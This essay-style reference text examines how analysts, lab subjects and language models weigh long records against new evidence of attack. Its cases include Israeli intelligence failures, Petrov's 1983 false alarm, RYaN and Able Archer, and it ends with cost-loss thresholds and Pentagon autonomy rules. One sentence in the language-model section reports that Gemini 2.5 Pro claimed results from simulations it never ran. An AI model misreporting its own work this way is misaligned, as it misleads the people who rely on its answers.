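Betts's argument is strongest against the hope that better analysis will always produce a confident warning in time. It is weaker against the charge that Israel gave a thin record too much weight, because that charge does not require anyone to have predicted the date. In both cases Israel was able to respond moderately to a moderate probability of attack. After Hussein's visit Dayan, the defence minister, still thought war unlikely, but he sent reinforcements that doubled the number of Israeli tanks on the Golan, and Brookings credits them with saving that front. Israel made no comparable move in Gaza, where Southern Command recalled brigade commanders but left battalion commanders on weekend leave. The army's inquiry, according to Ynet, concluded that the troops could have been better prepared without giving the source away.

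## How people and language models weigh old and new evidence

The Israeli officers of 1973 and 2023 let a short, reassuring record outweigh new signs of attack. People also make the opposite mistake and give new evidence too much weight. Laboratory experiments can measure both mistakes, because the experimenter knows the process that produces the evidence and can calculate the right answer.

### The two urns

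Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, had students watch a computer draw coloured balls from an urn that held mostly red ones. Before each draw, the computer could switch permanently to a blue urn with the proportions reversed. After each ball, the students gave the probability that the switch had happened. The screen always showed the hazard rate (here the chance of a switch before each draw) and the mix of balls in each urn, which determines a ball's likelihood ratio. A blue ball is 1.5 times as likely after a switch as before it when the urns are split 60 to 40, and 9 times as likely when they are split 90 to 10.

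The formula given earlier for updating the odds of a single change gives the correct answer. If the first two balls are blue, the chance of a switch is 7% when the ratio is 1.5 and the hazard rate is 2%, and 96% when the ratio is 9 and the hazard rate is 20%.

In the first study, 40 students each judged 18 sequences of ten balls, covering 12 combinations of ratio and hazard rate. They won or lost up to 10 cents on each answer. Massey and Wu compared each change in a student's estimate with the change Bayes' rule required given that student's previous estimate, so one early mistake did not make every later answer look wrong. A blue ball should have raised the typical estimate by 15.8 points, but it raised it by 8.4.

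The second study, with 32 students, used sequences of six balls, chosen so that the correct final answer was about 40%, 50% or 60% for every combination of ratio and hazard rate. For example, the correct answer is about 41% for three red balls followed by three blue ones when the ratio is 1.5 and the hazard rate 5%, and also for red, red, blue, red, blue, red when the ratio is 4 and the hazard rate 15%. The students tended to answer too high when balls were weak evidence and switches were rare, and too low when balls were strong evidence and switches were common.

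In the third study, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 69% for a perfect observer, and changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have. The table compares the two extreme combinations in the first and third studies.

| | Ratio 1.5, hazard rate 2% (2.5% in the third study) | Ratio 9, hazard rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the estimate after a blue ball, by Bayes' rule | 5.6 points | 23.1 points |
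| Rise in the students' estimates | 2.2 points | 11.6 points |
| True chance of a switch when students first predicted blue | 11% | 90% |

The first study is weaker evidence than it looks. The students fell further short on the right of the table when the gap is measured in percentage points, as Massey and Wu predicted, but they did slightly worse on the left when it is measured as a share of the required rise. The last row probably also overstates the pattern. With a ratio of 9, one blue ball can raise the chance of a switch from 20% or less to about 70%, so even a perfect observer would start predicting blue only when that chance was well above 50%, and a few careless early guesses would lower the 11%. The second study avoids these problems because the correct answers are the same in every combination, and it found the same pattern.

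### System neglect

Massey and Wu call the cause system neglect. People react mainly to the signals they see, and too little to the system that produces them, meaning how reliable the signals are and how often the regime changes. The idea extends work by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky. Suppose a coin lands on one side 70% of the time, and you have to work out which side. Getting 32 heads in 60 tosses is stronger evidence for heads than getting four in five, though it looks less convincing. The likelihood ratio depends on the number of heads minus the number of tails, so it is about 30 for the long run and about 13 for the short one.

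Massey and Wu fitted a formula to the first study's answers to estimate the hazard rates and ratios the students were implicitly using. The students treated a hazard rate of 2% as about 3.4% and one of 20% as about 10%. They treated a ball's ratio of 1.5 as 2.1 and a ratio of 9 as about 5.5.

System neglect predicts where people will overreact more or less than elsewhere, but not whether they will overreact overall. In the first study they underreacted in 11 of the 12 combinations, while in the third they overreacted on average. Massey and Wu suggest that this may be because people can adjust a percentage in small steps but have to switch outright when choosing a colour. If so, an officer who picks an alert level may react more sharply to the same report than an analyst who writes down a probability.

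*Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, a later brain-scanning study by Wang, Wu and Wu in the journal eLife, found the same pattern. The 30 participants in its main experiment were given hazard rates of 1%, 5% or 10%, but treated 1% as 3.7% and 10% as 6.5%. In comments published with the article, a reviewer objected that the same data would result if people pulled every stated number towards the average of those they had met in the experiment, shaded their answers towards 50%, or ignored the numbers altogether. Wang and colleagues replied that the 2005 studies had already dealt with such effects, partly by comparing sequences with the same correct answer. That comparison is evidence against shading towards 50%, which would have affected all those sequences alike. It doesn't rule out a pull towards the average, because the students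 in 2005 also met many different systems.

### Whether practice helps

An experiment on learning bears on this objection, though its purpose was different. Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, gave each of 240 students a single combination of ratio and hazard rate for all 20 sequences, and told them after each sequence when the switch had occurred. There was no longer a range of systems to average over. The pattern was somewhat weaker than in 2005 but still clear, so averaging within the experiment cannot be the whole explanation. (The students may still have brought a general sense of how often things change from outside the laboratory.)

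Practice helped only a little. The students earned $11.05 on average, compared with $12.95 for a perfect observer and $8.00 for someone who always answered 50%. Earnings trended upwards for 131 of the 240, just over half. Most of the learning happened when the ratio was 9. By the last four sequences, underreaction seemed weaker, but overreaction was, if anything, slightly stronger.

People can come close to the correct answers by adding a fixed number of points after each blue ball and another fixed number, usually negative, after each red one. The best increase for a blue ball is about 5 points in the noisiest, most stable system and 58 in the most precise, least stable one. Anyone who adds 25 in both will overreact in the first and underreact in the second.

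Li, Massey and Wu attributed some of the difference in learning to the feedback. In one system with a ratio of 9, the rule that would have earned most on one particular sequence earned an average of 76 cents on the others, and never less than 48. In another, with a ratio of 3, a rule chosen the same way earned an average of 22 cents and lost 64 on its worst sequence. A student in the second system could easily learn the wrong lesson from the last sequence. Warning staff get even poorer feedback, since they may go a whole career without seeing a real attack.

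### An analyst checking an alarm

What follows is inference from students and coloured balls, not a finding about warning centres.

Strategic nuclear warning resembles the condition that produced overreaction, because attacks are extremely rare and false alarms do happen. A fast-changing cyber campaign is closer to the condition that produced underreaction, at least where the evidence is precise, such as a match with known malicious code. In a hypothetical example, an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 warns of a nuclear strike that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming on any given day. This alarm should raise the chance of attack to only about 1%. A second alarm, with a ratio of only 20, warns of a new break-in during a cyber campaign that produces one every ten days, and it should raise the chance to 69%. An analyst who felt 40% sure after each alarm would be overreacting to the first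 and underreacting to the second.

The historical cases don't fit the laboratory result neatly. Israel's analysts underreacted to ambiguous signs of a rare event, and the duty officer in the Soviet false alarm of 1983 doubted the warning. The students in the laboratory had no theory to defend and no colleagues worn out by false alarms. Massey and Wu expected people with a stake in the old regime to be slower to notice its end. So I would trust the laboratory result for a narrower claim, that people adjust too little for the reliability of a signal and the rarity of the event it warns of.

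Printing those two figures next to the alarm is unlikely to be enough, since the students had them on the screen the whole time. It seems safer for the machine to do the multiplication, as in the CIA's trials, and show the resulting probability. The analyst can then spend the time checking whether the inputs are still true.

### Language models

A language model that combines reports into one assessment faces the same task. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how much new evidence it takes to move a model's estimate. They gave models the results of 64 coin tosses, either listed one by one or summarised as a count, and then 16 new tosses. From the change in the estimate, they calculated how many new tosses the old evidence counted for. The correct figure is 64, which gives the new tosses 20% of the weight. The table shows the results for five of the nine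 open-weight models (models anyone can download) when they were asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses.

| Model | Worth of 64 tosses written out | Worth of 64 tosses summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 |

A figure below 64 means that the model overweights new evidence. At 20, the 16 new tosses get 44% of the weight, and at 151 they get 10%. The same model can therefore overreact to noise when it reads the full record and give new evidence too little weight when it reads a summary. Larger models did no better. Changing the question also had an effect. When the researchers asked Qwen3.5-397B for the chance of heads on the next toss instead, the summary was worth 25 tosses rather than 9. Compressing ten years of incidents into one line could unintentionally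 change how a threat-assessment system responds to this week's reports.

Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, removed most of the error. With reasoning, three of the Qwen models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses appeared as a summary or as a full record. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 came close to 64 in both forms, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55% to 73% of the weight of the full record.

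The results are similar on harder problems. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented classes of proteins and gave models the starting probabilities, the exact reliability of each laboratory test and the test results. Five open-weight models answering without reasoning strayed far from Bayes' rule. With reasoning, three of them came close to the exact answer, and Gemma-4-31B matched a perfect observer throughout. When the probabilities were too complex to work out by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of simulations that it had not run. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and its answers were nearly correct. Models also contradicted themselves in more than half of the scenarios in almost every test when asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, but modern models rarely did so within one conversation. A warning centre should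 be wary of comparing scores from separate sessions.

Classic base-rate neglect seems to occur mostly in models that answer without calculating. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that GPT-4 ignored base rates about as often as people do. But in *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), nearly all the GPT-4 and GPT-4o runs calculated the answer from both the prior and the sample. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet combined their own estimates accurately, but over 95% of the likelihood ratios they gave were infinite. An infinite ratio makes the answer certain whatever the base rate, so the test could not show whether the models would have neglected it.

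Whether models overweight the latest item depends on the test. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models favoured the claim closest to the question. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), Gemini and GPT agents followed the last outcome and almost ignored earlier ones. By contrast, when researchers moved one piece of evidence among nine neutral ones in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Qwen3 shifted its estimate most when that evidence came first, with or without reasoning. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, link the direction of the bias to whether the question comes during the evidence or only at the end. An operator can't correct for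 a bias whose direction varies, but can run the same reports in several orders and see whether the answer changes.

Some models also update too little. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that in a card-sorting game whose hidden rule changes, most models' errors came more often from sticking to the old rule than from random slips, while the reverse was true for people. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) found that after an unannounced switch and a single wrong answer, people were back above 90% accuracy and models were at about 80%. *DERELAB* (2026) found confirmation bias, a tendency to discount evidence against an existing belief, in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, but almost none in Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning.

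### Trusting the machine's answer

An analyst who relies on such a system also has to keep updating an estimate of how reliable it is. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people revised their estimates of an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. If a tool's recent errors justified lowering the estimate from 95% to 75%, users like these would still put it at about 85%. The tasks were not military, and the stakes in a warning centre could make people either more suspicious of the AI or more deferential to it.

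The study recommends showing users the tool's verified record and the number of cases in it. For a warning system, that record would have to cover missed threats as well as alarms, because a tool's performance can decline, as the Android malware classifier's did, without its alarms looking any worse.

Questioning a model's answer is also an unreliable check. Kumaran and colleagues (2025) found in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* that language models stick to their first answers yet give too much weight to criticism. A model that changes its answer when an analyst objects may be reacting only to the objection, so the analyst learns more by giving it new evidence or by running the case again without saying which answer seemed wrong.

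## Choosing when recent evidence should change the response

The right response to a possible attack depends on the response's harms and benefits as well as the chance of the attack. A commander may be right to cancel leave even if they think an attack is unlikely, but a probable attack may still not justify striking first.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Call the probability of an attack p, the loss it would cause L, the cost of a precaution C, and the share of the loss that the precaution would avert a. A defender who does nothing expects to lose p × L. One who takes the precaution pays C for certain and expects to lose a further p × (1 − a) × L. The precaution is the better choice when

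p > C / (a × L)

A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the threat, p, is higher than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would avert. If a precaution costs 1 and would avert half of a loss of 1,000, the threshold is 1/500, or 0.2%. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule and use it for decisions such as whether to salt a road.

At a threat probability of exactly 0.2%, the defender takes the precaution unnecessarily 499 times out of 500 on average and still breaks even. A long run of needless alerts therefore does not prove that the threshold is too low.

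Sometimes the defender can apply the rule without knowing which base rate is right. In the example that opened this reference, the chance of attack after an alarm is 9% if attacks still come on 1 day in 1,000, and 66% if they now come on 1 day in 50. Both are far above the 0.2% threshold. On a day without an alarm, the chance is about 0.005% or 0.1%, both below the threshold. So if the precaution lasts a day, the defender should take it after every alarm and on no other day.

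A precaution that costs 150 and averts the same loss of 500 is worth taking when the chance of an attack is above 30%. After an alarm, the chance is above 30% at the new rate but not at the old one, so here the defender does have to judge whether the regime has changed. The change doesn't have to be likely. If its probability was 18% before the alarm, the chance of an attack after the alarm is 30%, and the precaution breaks even.

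C is easy to underestimate. Repeated alerts tire crews and lead them to ignore later ones. An opponent may also mistake a precaution for preparations to attack. If a mobilisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a war that costs 1,000, that risk adds 1 to C and raises the threshold from 0.2% to 0.4%. But a visible precaution may also deter the attack, a benefit the formula leaves out. Nobody can measure L exactly either, but the thresholds for different responses can differ by factors of hundreds, so a rough estimate is often enough to tell them apart.

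### Why a strike needs much stronger evidence

Suppose the response is to strike first. If an attack was coming, the strike averts a share a of the loss. If none was coming, the strike starts a war, which costs W. Striking is better than doing nothing only when

p / (1 − p) > W / (a × L)

If the strike would avert half of the 1,000 lost in an attack, and a mistaken strike would start a war that also causes a loss of 1,000, the strike is justified only when the probability of an attack is above 67% (odds of 2 to 1). That threshold is more than 300 times the one for the minor precaution, which averts the same loss but wastes only 1 if no attack is coming.

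The option to wait further raises the probability needed to justify an immediate strike. Suppose p is 70%, just above the threshold. Striking at once leaves an expected loss of 650, against 700 for doing nothing. Now suppose a second sensor can settle the question within an hour, but the delay reduces the share of the loss that a strike averts from 50% to 40%. Waiting, and striking only if the attack is real, lowers the expected loss to 420. An irreversible response should therefore wait for any good information that will arrive in time. Nuclear planners worry that such information won't arrive before an attack destroys their means of retaliating.

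### The satellite alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. It then reported four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the Serpukhov-15 command centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. No missiles arrived. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhaust.

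Petrov explained his reasons in interviews after the Soviet Union collapsed. He had been trained to expect a massive American first strike, so an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him. The system was new and he did not fully trust it. Ground radars, which work independently of the satellites, had detected nothing. He told *The Washington Post* in 1999 that he had a funny feeling in his gut, and the BBC in 2013 that he had never been quite sure.

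Some invented numbers illustrate how strong the first reason was. Suppose that only 1% of real first strikes would open with five missiles, and that the new system falsely reports such an attack once a year. The likelihood ratio of the alarm is then about 3.7. If the chance of an attack on any given day was 1 in 100,000, the alarm raises it to 1 in 27,000. Relations were very tense that month because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, but even a daily chance of 1 in 1,000 would rise only to 1 in 270. An alarm showing hundreds of missiles would have been much stronger evidence. If 95% of real strikes would look like that and the system made such a mistake once a century, the ratio would be about 35,000, and a chance of 1 in 100,000 would become 26%.

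The blank radar screens were at first no evidence against an attack. A radar on Soviet territory cannot detect an American missile until it rises above the horizon, well into a flight of about half an hour. Until then the screens would be blank whether or not missiles were coming, so the likelihood ratio was 1. After that point, blank screens would be strong evidence against an attack. If the radars detect 95% of real launches, screens that stayed blank would have cut the probability of an attack from 1 in 270 to about 1 in 5,500.

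A chance of 1 in 270 would have justified a quiet, low-effort precaution, but a launch would have been a catastrophic mistake. Petrov's reasoning could still have failed, because he relied on a theory about how the opponent would behave, much as Israel did in 1973, and Soviet leaders themselves feared a small surprise strike on their command posts. Relying on a theory was less dangerous in Petrov's case because the radars would report within minutes, in time for his superiors to act.

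Later accounts disagree about how much depended on Petrov. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could have decided to launch based on data from a single system, and that radars and intelligence would have had to confirm the attack. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, also argues that a satellite alarm alone would not have led to a launch. But a report of a real attack would have reached nervous leaders with very little time to think. The Soviet military kept the incident secret until the 1990s, so most of the details come from what Petrov and his former commander, Yuri Votintsev, remembered years later.

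### RYaN, a computer that counted signs of war

Petrov's alarm came during RYaN, a Soviet programme to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, named from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced it in 1981. KGB officers abroad looked for signs such as blood drives and lights burning late in defence ministries. Surviving files from the Stasi, the East German security service, include a catalogue of nearly 300 indicators. According to the files, KGB officers explained to their East German colleagues in 1984 how they planned to score the indicators by computer.

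A second computer model used about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data to express Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. The KGB considered a score of 60 safe, 70 desirable, and anything below 40 dangerously weak. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described the model in a 1990 report, which the US government declassified in 2015.

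That score measured weakness, which is at best indirect evidence of an attack. The United States had been much further ahead in the 1950s and had not attacked, so a fall from 60 to 45 should have raised the odds of an attack only a little.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later described how his colleagues reported alarming indicators that they did not believe in, because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then took the reports as confirmation. Suppose officers send in something alarming in 90% of quiet months and in 95% of months before an attack. One report then has a likelihood ratio of 1.06, which makes it very weak evidence. A computer that multiplied the ratios for 50 such reports as if they were independent would raise its estimate of the odds of an attack fifteenfold, even though one instruction from headquarters had produced them all.

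The extent of Soviet leaders' fear is still disputed. The advisory board concluded that the fear was probably real, while the historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that the leadership did not expect an imminent attack. RYaN would have been a poor guide in either case because it could not reliably tell the two situations apart.

### What favours recent evidence, and what favours the record

The examples so far suggest that recent evidence deserves more weight when

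- the opponent would find it hard to fake, or does not know that anyone is watching;
- several sources agree and do not share a sensor, a database or a harmless cause;
- the opponent has gained a capability or a motive that it lacked during the quiet years;
- the past record is thin, with few comparable cases or only a few years of the present government;
- the response it would justify is cheap and easy to reverse.

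The long record deserves more weight when

- the opponent can produce the evidence at will, or would gain from the defender's reaction;
- the reports go back to one source, or the defender has recently changed how it collects them;
- nothing outside the data explains why a new regime should have begun;
- the record contains many cases in which a similar opponent could have attacked and did not;
- the response is expensive or irreversible.

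The first two conditions in each list limit the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. The next two affect the starting odds, and the last sets the threshold for acting, so counting how many conditions point each way would be a mistake.

NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983 was ambiguous from Moscow's perspective because staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, which they would also follow before a real attack.

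| Condition | What Moscow could see | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to fake | NATO held the exercise every year and could repeat it at will | Long record |
| Independent sources | Many RYaN reports, answering the same instructions | Long record |
| New capability or motive | American Pershing II missiles were about to arrive in West Germany, minutes from Soviet territory | Recent evidence |
| Thin record | 34 years without an attack since the Soviet Union first tested a bomb | Recent evidence, weakly |
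| Cheap, reversible response | Some aircraft could go on higher alert, though the other side might notice | Recent evidence |

After 34 years without an attack, the yearly risk could still be as high as about 8%, or 0.024% a day. If the exercise and the new missiles together had a likelihood ratio of 10, the chance of an attack that day would be at most 0.24%, barely enough to justify a precaution with a threshold of 0.2%. A strike with a threshold of 67% would have required a likelihood ratio above 8,000.

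According to declassified American records, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US air forces in Europe, noticed this and advised against raising the Western alert. The advisory board later credited the officers in charge with doing the right thing by instinct. A Western alert would have added a genuine warning sign to the false ones Moscow already had.

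### Responding in steps

A defender can usually choose among several responses, so moderate evidence can justify a moderate one. The table uses invented figures for an attack that would cost 1,000. The last column compares each step with the one above it.

| Response | Cost | Loss averted if the attack comes | Better than doing nothing above | Better than the previous step above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
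| Send a second sensor to look | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Cancel leave and alert units | 1 | 500 | 0.2% | 0.23% |
| Mobilise reserves | 50 | 800 | 6% | 16% |
| Strike first | 1,000 if no attack was coming | 900 | 53% | 86% |

The last column is the one to use. Mobilising looks worthwhile at 10% when the alternative is to do nothing, since it costs 50 and saves 80 on average. But alerting the units already saves 50 of those 80 at a cost of 1, so mobilising costs 49 more and saves only another 30. The same comparison raises the threshold for a strike from 53% to 86%, even on the generous assumption that the strike averts nearly all the loss.

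The first step also improves p by adding a second sensor, a benefit the table leaves out. It helps against decoys too, because a defender who responds to every alarming sign by looking again gives an opponent much less to exploit than one who mobilises.

Increases in alert level should also expire. If an alert lapses after, say, 72 hours unless someone renews it with a reason, a burst of noise keeps the defender on raised alert for only three days. Without an end date, the raised alert may become normal, and an opponent who can easily trigger it can keep the defender there. But an opponent who learns the schedule can wait for hour 73, so renewals shouldn't be predictable.

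### Showing the estimates separately

A single probability can hide how much the risk depends on whether the regime has changed, which is what the commander most needs to know. In the earlier example, the chance of attack after the alarm is 30%. That figure combines a 63% chance that the old regime still holds, in which case the chance of attack is 9%, with a 37% chance that a new one has begun, in which case it is 66%. The alarm raised the probability of a change from 18% to 37%. Displaying the long-run estimate, the recent estimate and the probability of a change beside the blended figure would make this clear.

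The extra numbers affect what to do next. At 30%, taking the precaution that costs 150 is exactly as good as not taking it. If the commander could find out which regime holds, they would take the precaution only under the new one, for an expected gain of about 67, nearly half the precaution's cost. The money is better spent on finding out which regime holds. If a single stable regime had produced the same 30%, there would be no change to investigate.

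The display could also do harm, because a commander given three numbers can pick the one that supports a decision already made. System neglect is another reason to keep the blended figure on the screen. The probability of a change should also be shown with a range, because the hazard rate used to calculate it is often a guess. A fairly cheap trial with working analysts would show whether they use the separate numbers well.

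### What military rules require when conditions change

The most detailed public rules concern weapons and apply only marginally to warning software. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, governs weapons that select and engage targets on their own once an operator has activated them. With some exceptions, three senior officials have to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

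A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Two other requirements also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The service that owns the weapon must work with the Pentagon's research and testing offices to monitor whether changes in the weapon's design or environment call for more testing. Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data.

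The directive's requirement for a new senior review applies to variants of an approved weapon. If the opponent changes but the weapon does not, the duty that clearly applies is to monitor and retest. The directive does not specify how much change is enough to require retesting, set a deadline for the tests, or tell units to stop using the weapon in the meantime. It does require commanders to use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing and approval, which a cautious commander could take as a reason to withdraw it from untested conditions.

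Recent evidence is hardest to act on when it requires retraining the model. Before DOD revised its autonomous weapons directive in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* asked whether every retrained model would need a new senior review, and warned that this could become an insurmountable barrier. It recommended that officials approve the process for producing new training data and testing updates, and state in advance which new features would trigger another review. The revised directive lets small updates through without a senior review, but it doesn't define "substantially," the word it uses to set the threshold for one. It also doesn't provide for approving a retraining process in advance. It requires AI in weapons to resist spoofing, but doesn't specify how long to hold new data for checks before training on them. An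 update trained on planted data could go through the same process as one that corrects an outdated baseline.

Some of the systems that have to react fastest are exempt from senior review. These include supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks by missiles or drones, though the testing requirements still apply to them. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons, so it does not apply to a programme that only estimates the chance of an invasion.

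The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, describes a requirement to notify Congress of such waivers within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration. Outsiders can't easily judge how strictly officials interpret "substantially." DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process.

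The 2023 text was still the latest version in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July. Annual reviews make sense for changing technology, but an opponent can change its methods many times in a year.

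The memorandum also requires agencies to use contracts or other means to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Under that rule, a supplier could not quietly retrain a threat classifier. The memorandum does not say which official gives the approval, or how quickly. It calls for standard testing methods for national-security AI within 120 days, which may fill some of the gaps.

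A separate question is whether the new directive will cover software that advises people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still apply the definition of an autonomous weapon mainly to drones and munitions, and that it should extend to the software that chooses targets and directs those weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* that Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the update would guard against the risks of targeting recommendations from AI decision-support systems. Software that only issues warnings could fall outside even the wider definition. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the 2026 defence act requires a standard framework for assessing AI models the Pentagon already uses, which might cover warning software.

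Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would write the review process into law and require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could supply the false-alarm rates that likelihood ratios depend on. It bans AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but a false alarm like Oko's could still reach the person who makes that decision. The draft's passage through Congress is uncertain, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office responsible for the operational tests by two thirds.

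British and NATO policy is more general. The Cove, an Australian Army website, summarises the British standard in Joint Service Publication 936 as "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's as appropriate judgement and care with clear human responsibility. These standards establish who is responsible for a system, but not when it needs new tests. NATO's principles call for testing throughout a system's life, within its defined uses, but leave members to decide how much an opponent can change before those tests are out of date.
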